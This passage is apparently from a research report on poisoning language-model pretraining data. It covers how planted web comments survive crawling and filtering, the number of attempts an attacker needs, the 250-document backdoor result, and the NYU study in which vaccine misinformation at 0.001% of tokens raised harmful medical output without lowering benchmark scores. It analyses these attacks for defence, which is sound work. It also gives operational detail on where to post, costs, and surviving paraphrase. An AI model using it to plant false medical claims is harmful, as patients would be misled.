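A schedule matters most on sites where somebody removes false text, and in most cases the attacker doesn't need a better one. If the false article is on his own site, no moderator will remove it, so $\Delta$ in the inequality above is unlimited and he can post the article at any time before the crawler's visit. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl is hard to defend because it has no trusted earlier copy to compare with and no curator who can spot malicious edits, and because a web page can legitimately change completely between two visits.

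Some people already publish text meant for crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 involving "tarpits", which use up a crawler's time and bandwidth. Most of these actions concern tools that generate text or code. The operator of such a tool controls only what their own site serves, not whether a crawler visits or what happens to the text afterwards.

Whether the crawler comes depends a good deal on links. In Allison and Nagel's exchange in *URL seeds?* (2024), Sebastian Nagel explains that Common Crawl chooses its starting addresses by sampling from each registered domain. The size of the sample depends on the domain's rank by harmonic centrality, which for a domain $x$ is

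$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to $x$. A domain that links directly to $x$ adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds a half, and one with no path to $x$ adds nothing. A new site that nobody links to therefore starts with very poor odds. A comment on an established health blog gets the benefit of the blog's rank, which is one reason an attacker might prefer to write on other people's sites.

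Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler uses earlier visits to estimate how often each page changes. It returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, which leaves more time for new pages and those that change often. The crawler will therefore probably visit a false article less often over time if the article never changes. One visit may still be enough, because the archive keeps what the crawler collected and corpus builders commonly combine many months of crawls.

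No one can say with much confidence what share of the web a crawl covers. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) note that the completeness of a web archive remains difficult to measure, and propose estimating it from the overlap between successive crawls. An attacker with a single page therefore can't be sure that a crawl will include it, while one with pages on hundreds of sites can expect the crawler to find some of them.

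Commercial laboratories run their own crawlers, usually without announcing when they will visit which page. A site's owner can see these visits in the server logs, but only afterward. An attacker therefore needs luck to time a frontrunning edit just before a crawl, whereas planted text that stays online can be collected whenever a crawler visits.

Comments fall somewhere between the two cases. The attacker doesn't control the page, its owner may delete what he writes, and he can't predict the crawler's visit closely enough to post just before it. If the owner removes a false comment after one day and the crawler visits once a month at an unpredictable time, the comment has about one chance in thirty of being there when the crawler arrives.

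### From a comment to a training document

Graf and colleagues tried to measure how much planted text survives the whole journey. They call their method HalfLife. It splits the journey into three stages and multiplies the probability of getting through each one:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}\mid\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered}\mid\text{captured})$$

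They applied it to comments, using pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. In the first stage, they scanned 181,857 pages for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The researchers replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with their own texts, then ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3. The planted texts were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, and extraction kept 71.9% of them. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, but they set up private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, with its default settings. Comments they posted there without an account appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

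In the third stage, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters, described earlier, and only 5.5% passed. The table shows how many of a million crawled pages would remain after each stage at the rates they measured.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
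| Page passes the simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall probability is about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the three published rates multiply to 0.13%.) Deduplication made no difference.

These filters evaluate whole pages. A planted comment gets through if the article and the other comments make an acceptable English document, and its own content has little influence on the result. One comment that passed all the filters claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived.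 This didn't significantly improve survival, presumably because the rest of the page mattered more.

An attacker who runs his own site writes the whole page, so the filters would evaluate his text directly. Graf and colleagues didn't measure how often such pages survive filtering. A well-written English article would probably have a survival rate well above 5.5%, since most pages in the study's sample were removed for breaking rules that such an article can easily satisfy.

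### How many attempts an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues take 250 surviving documents as a target, a number from experiments on backdoors that the next section examines. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker has to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. With the introduction's 0.15% it would be about 167,000. Either number is within the reach of software that posts comments automatically, as anyone who has run a blog will find easy to believe.

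Graf and colleagues' headline figure assumes an attacker who picks pages blindly, so it counts every page he looks at as an "attempt", including the 96.6% without comments. A selective attacker would need to do much less, because he can see when a page has nowhere to comment and skip it. If he posts only where comments exist, the probability that a page has them drops out of the calculation, and 250 survivors require about 6,300 posted comments. Sticking to English pages would lower the number again, because the language filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it.

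The attacker's task is harder than the 3.4% figure suggests, because that figure counts all pages with comments, including those where strangers can't post. In a separate count by platform, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment software, of which 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from visitors without an account. If the same share holds for the 3.4%, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to look at about 820,000 pages.

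That correction may be too severe, because the two counts seem inconsistent. The platform count came from 100 of Common Crawl's archive files. The December 2025 crawl held 2.16 billion pages. If it was divided into 100,000 files, as the June 2026 crawl was, then 100 files would hold about 2.2 million pages, and 17% of those would have had comment software. Pages open to anyone would be 3.9% of the total, close to the original 3.4%. Perhaps the larger count includes pages that have comment software but no comments yet. Graf and colleagues don't reconcile the two counts, so the number of pages to try could be near 190,000 or several times that.

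Graf and colleagues' estimate also leaves out what happens between posting and crawling. They inserted their texts into pages that Common Crawl had already stored, which assumes that the site accepted the comment, that no one deleted it, and that the crawler visited the page. They acknowledge that server-side defences, which are not visible in the stored page, may reduce the real number of usable pages. Many sites hold a stranger's first comment for approval or pass it through a spam filter. If half of the comments got past these checks and half of the pages appeared in the next crawl, the attacker would need four times as many attempts. If most owners deleted the comments within a day, the attacker would need perhaps thirty times as many, by the reasoning above. These figures are guesses, but the correction could easily be larger than any of the measured uncertainties.

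The amount of text the attacker needs to plant matters even more. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments add up to 12,500 tokens, scattered through 250 pages that are mostly about something else. That may be enough if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but the attacker needs far more comments if it depends on their share of tokens. A dose of 0.001% of the tokens in C4, one of the smaller web corpora, is 1.5 million tokens, or about 30,000 surviving comments. At the measured rates, the attacker would have to try about 22 million pages, or hundreds of millions for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Full articles contain more text than comments, so fewer would be needed, but the attacker would have to get the crawler to visit them.

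Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber all the Wikipedia documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to poison that share, which would be about three million documents in a corpus built from one crawl of 2.2 billion pages. The comparison shows that comments offer a far larger opening than Wikipedia does, but it gives little indication of what a realistic campaign would achieve.

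All the survival rates come from one open pipeline. If another developer stripped comments before training, or set the quality threshold so high that few comment pages passed, the rate would drop towards zero. A laxer pipeline would let more planted text through. Nobody outside a commercial developer can tell whether its models fall above or below 0.13%.

### Routes that fail, and text that a model rewrites

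Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising, which lets a company pay a network to place text on thousands of respectable pages, doesn't get that text into a training corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, the stored page held only an empty placeholder, because the advertisement loads when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

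Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with one that does. Most of the slots now filled, but in 75.9% of cases the advertisement sat in a separate frame whose text never becomes part of the page. Another 5.6% contained text, but none of it was written by an advertiser. About two thirds of this text was Google's automatic list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

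They left out sponsored articles, reasoning that the publisher approves each one and an attacker couldn't place many. This exclusion may matter for medicine. A sponsored article about a drug can be part of the page in the same way as an editorial one, so a crawler would store it and extraction software would be unlikely to remove it. A company that wanted only a few dozen favourable documents on one product wouldn't need to place many.

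After filtering, planted text may also be rewritten, because some developers now use a language model to turn crawled pages into cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text, each in more than 250 documents that had passed the filters. They split the documents into paragraphs of up to 225 words and used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

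Rewriting removed almost all text that looked odd. Random character strings, meant to make a model produce nonsense, survived in 1.2% of documents, and a pattern of repeated questions survived in 1.0%. In documents meant to plant a backdoor for harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% but the trigger in only 6.7%, which would leave the backdoor useless in most of them. Claims that one thing is better than another, written in ordinary sentences, survived in 65.3% of documents.

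This is worrying in the case of selective poisoning, because the attack has no trigger for a paraphrase to remove, and a competent paraphrase keeps the claim while improving the prose around it. Applying the 65.3% figure to the comment estimate lowers the probability of inclusion from 0.13% to about 0.09%, and raises the number of pages an attacker must try from 190,000 to about 285,000 to get 250 documents included.

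A medical falsehood might survive paraphrasing less often than the claims in the test, which were favourable comparisons between similar things and so unlikely to prompt a correction. GPT-4o-mini's training data presumably contains many warnings that warfarin and ibuprofen are a dangerous combination. If the model were given a paragraph that calls them safe, it might copy the error, since its instructions mention only style, or it might correct the sentence or add a warning. Repeating the test with false drug advice would be an inexpensive way to find out.

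## Why a targeted falsehood differs from random noise

Planted text that gets through curation joins web text that already contains wrong doses, garbled drug names and cures that don't work. Models trained on this text still answer most medical questions sensibly. Whether a few hundred more errors make a difference depends largely on whether those errors are consistent with each other.

### Scattered errors and repeated ones

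Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements that the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen is 4,000 mg, and 50 that give some other number. Pretraining reduces the model's average error, and for this one blank the error is lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the statements:

$$p(x) = \frac{n_x}{N}$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of statements that give the answer $x$, and $N$ is the total, 1,050. If the 50 errors are slips that each give a different wrong dose, the true dose gets 95.2% of the probability and each wrong dose gets about 0.1%. If all 50 give 8,000 mg, the true dose's share is unchanged, but 8,000 mg gets 4.8%, fifty times as much as each wrong dose in the first case.

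Each statement raises the score of its own answer and lowers the scores of all the others. If 50 of the 1,050 statements each give a different wrong number, only one statement raises the score of any given wrong number, and the other 1,049 lower it, including the other 49 errors. Scattered errors therefore largely cancel. If all 50 give the same wrong number, they all raise its score.

The gap matters more as errors multiply. If 1,500 errors are spread evenly over 50 wrong doses, each wrong dose gets 1.2% and the true one 40%, so a chatbot that always gives the most probable answer is still right. If all 1,500 name 8,000 mg, that answer gets 60% and the same chatbot is wrong every time. (A chatbot that picks answers in proportion to their probability would be wrong 60% of the time in both cases, so scattered errors aren't harmless. They just don't add up to one particular false belief.)

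When a medical question has only two possible answers, such as whether warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. Honest mistakes on such questions therefore accumulate much as planted ones do, and an attacker would be adding to them.

Real models do slightly better than this tally, but mainly when the errors disagree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would split the probability evenly. With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. Models of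 up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. When the false rule supplied 60% of the examples, models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%.

The advantage over random errors was modest, and in the main experiment it was absent from the smaller models. One false rule, built differently from the rest, did somewhat worse than the correct answers, so consistency isn't the only factor. Errors are also often easier to detect in mathematics than in medicine. A model can in principle check one step of a calculation against another, but nothing in a sentence about acetaminophen shows that the number should be 4,000.

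Random noise in training data does little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter models on web text mixed with random tokens, like those a crawler stores when it decodes a page wrongly. The models' error on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

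Ru and colleagues explain this by noting that ordinary sentences don't begin like gibberish, so what a model learns about gibberish has little effect on its predictions after ordinary words. A false sentence about acetaminophen begins exactly as the true ones do, so it changes the same predictions the model uses to answer a patient's question. A model's tolerance of noise is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate false claims.

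Random poison does eventually reduce a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text, perplexity being a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. They found that it roughly follows

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of training tokens, and $C$ and $a$ vary with model size and training time. Selective poisoning needs far less text because it doesn't have to damage the whole model.

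### How a model picks up a fact from repetition

The tally assumes a model that processes every statement at once and can store every fact, but a real model processes the statements one at a time, with vast amounts of unrelated text in between.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched this happen. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented people and events, in most cases ten times at intervals of 100 training steps. Each encounter raised the probability of the right words, and the gain then faded. If $R$ is the fraction of the gain that remains, its change between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the last peak was roughly

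$$\Delta R \approx -a\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

so the model forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A fact sticks when the next encounter comes before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold": if encounters are too far apart, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion one, but neither learned new facts more readily late in training than early.

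Other experiments show roughly how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and varied how often each person appeared. Their small models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and learned most of the rest after about 10 to 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models of 360 million parameters improved rapidly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

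Those facts were invented, so the models had learned nothing that contradicted them. False claims about the real world seem harder to plant. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, an existing model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The rate of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500, so most of the attempts still failed.

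Varying the wording also affects the result. Chang and colleagues found that exact repeats gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, so the two ended up about level. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on one repeated sentence often gave only approximately correct answers when they had to apply the fact, and that varied restatements greatly reduced this problem. A falsehood that appears in many forms is therefore more likely to affect the answer to a question its author never anticipated.

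Training documents also don't all influence a model equally. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 further on conflicting biographies of the same invented people. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of tests, and favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger models. Models also favoured sources that agreed with most of the other training text. The preference for formal style gives accurate medical writing an advantage over careless forum posts, but it would give the same advantage to a false article written in the style of a journal.

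Whether a model believes a false claim may depend more on the claim's plausibility than on any label marking it as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that clear warnings that documents were false weakened the planted belief when the claim was egregious, but had little or no effect when it was more plausible. Many dangerous medical claims, such as a slightly wrong dose, are plausible.

### Share of the corpus and share of the subject

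A dose that looks tiny against the whole corpus can be most of what the corpus contains on one subject. Suppose an attacker gets $k$ poison documents of $\ell$ tokens each into a corpus of $N$ tokens that has $m$ true documents on the same point. The two shares are

$$\text{share of corpus} = \frac{k\ell}{N}, \qquad \text{share of subject} = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

Corpus size doesn't appear in the second formula. It matters only because a larger corpus usually contains more true documents on the subject.

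False documents can make up most of what a corpus contains on a subject while being a tiny share of the whole corpus. Jia and colleagues found only 12 documents in Dolma that give the hospital abbreviation "AVSS" with its meaning. If an attacker added fifty 500-token articles with a false meaning, they would be 81% of the documents that define the abbreviation, but only 25,000 of the corpus's 2.3 trillion tokens, or about 0.000001%. On a subject with 100,000 true documents, the attacker would need more than 400,000 false ones to reach 81%.

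True statements about a rare subject also do little to counter a falsehood, because models often fail to learn them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Model size and the topic's presence in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families. *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that, besides frequency, learning may also depend on when a fact enters training and how documents refer to its subject.

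Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of statements about a subject that were false. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that covered only 52 established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it only 27–33% of the time, presumably because they had already learned the true answers in their original pretraining. At 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time.

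One result doesn't fit the argument about rare subjects. Concrete facts that are common in ordinary text shifted more than specialised ones, although the models saw equal amounts of false text about each. If earlier true statements protected a fact in proportion to their number, the common facts should have shifted less. The specialised facts may have differed in other ways, and 52 is a small sample, but rarity may not always make a false claim easier to plant.

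### The 250-document result

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), using the largest such experiments at the time.

The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight configurations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the corpus and trained with three random seeds per number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

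The attack was a backdoor meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts, measured how much the perplexity of the output rose, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Although the share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model, the effect hardly changed. If poisoning had required 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison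 the largest model.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples poisoned. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

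#### Why the number mattered more than the share

The random tokens in these documents resemble the noise that did little harm in the experiments of Ru and colleagues, but every poison document puts them after the same trigger, which appears nowhere else. The lack of overlap that protects ordinary text from noise also keeps ordinary text from weakening the backdoor. The poison documents supply all the training data on what follows the trigger, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

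That can't be the whole explanation, because models forget. In the largest runs, a poison document appeared about once in every billion tokens, compared with once in every 48 million for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard ratio. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the longer gaps. They also suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of training steps that include poison. When they packed many poison documents into the same step, the attack needed more of them.

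They acknowledge that they tested only a few simple backdoors and that more complex behaviour may require more documents. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, a question covered below in the section on whether false beliefs last.

### Claims that true pages contradict

The number 250 doesn't transfer directly to medicine. Clean text never contradicts a backdoor, but it contains many sentences about the dose of acetaminophen, and each one counteracts the false claim. An invented disease such as bixonimania is closer to a backdoor, since hardly anyone had written about it before the hoax. A new drug with a few dozen pages about it would fall between bixonimania and childhood vaccines, which are furthest from a backdoor because so much has been written about them.

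Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that whether a model learns facts depends on their share of the training data, even when nothing contradicts them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they mixed invented biographies into web text and found a sharp threshold. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

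Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever reduces its average error most, so a fact that comes up too rarely isn't worth storing. The minimum frequency falls as models grow. In their measurements, it was roughly

$$f_{\min} \propto M^{-1.15}$$

for a model with $M$ parameters.

The threshold $f_{\min}$ is a share of the corpus, so the number of documents an attacker needs is proportional to $f_{\min}$ times the size of the corpus. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus grows in proportion to $M$, and the number needed changes only as $M^{-0.15}$. It would fall by a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As long as corpus and model grow together, a threshold that is really a share can therefore look like a nearly constant number of documents.

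The two rules give different predictions when a developer trains a model on much more text per parameter than the standard ratio. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 1,900 training tokens per parameter. A fact would need over 90 times as many documents as at the standard ratio if it must make up a minimum share of the text, but no more if it needs only a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues saw little difference when they doubled or halved the text for a model of fixed size, which favours the fixed-number rule. However, their test covered only a fourfold range and concerned backdoors rather than facts.

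Graf and colleagues provide evidence closer to the medical case. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter, on ordinary web text mixed with planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Pfizer over Moderna. There was no trigger. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the planted side. A clean model did so 52–55% of the time.

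With poison at a constant 0.001% of tokens, the shift grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, while the amount of poison text grew twentyfold. The results can also be compared where the amount of poison is about the same but its share of tokens differs tenfold. The token counts below are calculated from the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter.

| Poison text in tokens | Smaller model and share | Shift in points | Larger model and share | Shift in points |
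|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the amount of poison predicts the effect well and its share of the corpus hardly matters, but in the second row the more diluted poison was clearly less effective. Model size grows with the corpus, and larger models learn faster, which may hide the effect of dilution. The claim "Pfizer is better than Moderna" is also easier to plant than a false dose, because few pages flatly contradict it.

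### What 0.001% means in articles

The two rules differ greatly in practice. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it is 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles. One determined person could conceivably publish 2,000 articles, but publishing 300,000 would take a large operation, and all of them would have to survive curation.

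If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the growth of training corpora gives no protection and probably makes the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to publish. If it needs a fixed share of the corpus, growth protects the largest corpora quite well.

For a claim that true pages contradict, the answer probably lies between these two and depends on the subject. Suppose the smaller corpus has 1,000 true articles on a drug, and the larger one, with 150 times as much text, has 150,000. Then 250 false articles would be 20% of the articles on the drug in the smaller corpus and 0.17% in the larger one. But the web has a limited number of pages on an obscure drug. If it has only 1,000 true articles and the smaller corpus already includes them all, the larger corpus adds no more, and the false articles are still 20% of the total.

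The cleanest test would be to train models of one size on corpora of different sizes, keeping the number of documents that make a false medical claim fixed and varying the number of true documents separately. Until someone does this, any result reported as a percentage is hard to apply to a larger corpus. That includes the best-known figure in the medical literature, from a New York University team, which found that a model gave more harmful answers when vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens.

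## The New York University experiment on The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little false text it takes to make a language model write harmful medical advice, and whether the usual tests would reveal the problem. They replaced part of The Pile with medical misinformation, trained models on the altered text, and compared them with models trained on clean text. They found that replacing 0.001% of training tokens made a model more likely to spread medical errors, while its scores on common medical benchmarks matched those of a clean model.

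### The medical text in The Pile

The team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology news site TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. That is an average of over 230,000 mentions per topic, so most of the topics can't have been so obscure that a handful of false pages would outnumber the true ones.

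Even the edited part of this text contains errors. PubMed still includes outdated treatments and tests, according to TechSpot.

The clean models therefore also learned some medical errors from the original Pile. The experiment measured how much more harmful text the poisoned models generated than these clean models, which were not an error-free baseline.

The Pile is a finished corpus, so nobody can add to it by publishing a web page. The experiment uses it as a stand-in for the corpora that developers will build from later crawls.

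### The false articles and the doses

The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the misinformation. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that the model produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. NYU Langone gives the example of a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

In the first tests, the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with misinformation. TechSpot describes these percentages as shares of the text on the subject, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.001%, which is a share of all training tokens. The team then gradually reduced the misinformation to find the smallest amount that still had an effect.

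The experiment replaced existing text, whereas a real attacker could add pages to the web but not remove other people's. This makes almost no difference at these doses, because replacing 1% of the text on a subject leaves 99 original documents for every false one, and adding the same number of false documents would leave 100.

To measure harm, the team had people rate passages the models had written. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers didn't know whether a passage came from a poisoned or a clean model. Blinding matters because a reviewer who expects bad advice from a model may judge its borderline sentences more harshly.

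### What the poisoned models wrote

The models trained with the larger doses produced more misinformation on the topics the false articles covered. They also wrote more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

This spread means that the attack was not perfectly selective by the earlier definition. One plausible reason is that an article about one drug usually mentions other drugs and diseases, so a false article can teach errors about those as well. The models may also have learned to write dubious medical prose more generally. Training another set of models on the same number of true articles written by GPT-3.5 would help separate the effect of the false claims from that of machine-written text.

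The best-known result comes from a test with vaccine misinformation. In a passage quoted by Tangermann, the team reports replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles of about 500 tokens each. Harmful content rose by 4.8%.

#### Is 4.8% a relative or an absolute rise?

The 4.8% rise could be absolute or relative. If a clean model wrote something harmful in 7% of passages, an absolute rise of 4.8 percentage points would bring this to 11.8%, but a relative rise of 4.8% would bring it only to about 7.3%.

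Tangermann and TechSpot don't specify which is meant. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, doesn't either, but he gives a P value of 0.03836, which makes it possible to work out which meaning is more likely. The P value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the poison had no effect. If reviewers rated $n$ passages from each of two models, then reaching a given P value requires about

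$$n \approx \frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)\,z^2}{d^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average share of harmful passages, $d$ is the difference between the two models, and $z$ is that difference measured in standard errors. A P value of 0.03836 in an ordinary two-sided test corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.07.

With a clean rate of 7%, an absolute rise of 4.8 points would need about 320 passages from each model, and a relative rise of 4.8% would need about 50,000. Clinicians can review several hundred passages but hardly 100,000, so the rise is very probably in percentage points. The 7% is an assumption, but even at 20% a relative rise would need about 15,000 passages from each model.

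The poisoned model wrote about one more harmful passage in every 21 than the unpoisoned model did. That increase would be serious in a chatbot with millions of users, but most of the poisoned model's passages were no worse.

TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The 7% and 4.8% figures may come from different tests, so the difference between them, a little over 2%, isn't a safe estimate of the clean model's error rate.

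#### How certain the result is

The P value also implies a wide margin of error. If 4.8 points is 2.07 standard errors, one standard error is about 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 9.3 points. The true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to about one extra harmful passage in every eleven.

The result at 0.001% also calls for caution because it came from a search for the smallest effective dose. Each further test makes it more likely that at least one result will fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, and this one is only just below it. However, the team also found harm at much larger doses, which makes a real effect at 0.001% more believable than this test alone would.

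A very rough estimate suggests that the size of the effect is plausible given the amount of other text about vaccines. If The Pile mentions vaccines as often as the average topic in the survey, it has about 230,000 mentions. If each of the 2,000 false articles mentioned vaccines ten times, they would supply about 8% of all mentions. Under the simple tally described in the previous section, a false claim with that share of the text would get a similar share of the probability.

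### What five dollars buys

The 2,000 vaccine articles cost the team US$5 to generate, or a quarter of a cent each. The team also estimated the cost of a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens. TechSpot reports the estimate as under US$100 for 40,000 articles.

The second estimate is the first one scaled up. A dose of 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each. This assumes that the attacker must poison the same share of the corpus whatever its size. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, 40,000 is an overestimate.

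Both prices cover only writing the articles. An attacker would also have to publish them where crawlers find them and get them through curation, which could cost far more. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 15 million pages to plant the same million tokens.

### GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 were not poisoned

The team did not corrupt well-known commercial models, though some accounts give that impression. NYU Langone writes that the researchers injected misinformation "into the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", which is wrong, or at least very badly worded.

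The team poisoned copies of a training corpus and trained its own models on them. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government patient-safety site, correctly describes the researchers as implanting false information in a training dataset. LLaMA 2 appears in the study's estimate of the cost an attack "would require". No outsider could have run this experiment on GPT-4, because OpenAI controls its training data and weights. The researchers did use a GPT model, GPT-3.5, to write the false articles.

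Tangermann exaggerates in a different way, calling the whole model "compromised" in the headline and writing in a caption that "the entire thing falls apart". The poisoned models in this study kept their ordinary abilities and did as well as clean ones on medical exams, which makes them harder to catch than a model that falls apart.

### Why the exam scores stayed the same

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team ran. Hospitals and developers use such benchmarks to decide whether a model knows enough medicine, so this result matters as much as the rise in harmful text.

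One reason is that an exam covers many topics and asks very little about each. If a benchmark has $N$ questions, of which $k$ concern the targeted subject, and poisoning lowers accuracy on those by $\delta$, the overall score falls by only

$$\Delta = \frac{k}{N}\,\delta$$

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the poisoning makes the model miss five of the vaccine questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Its score drops by half a percentage point. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points, so the drop would attract little notice.

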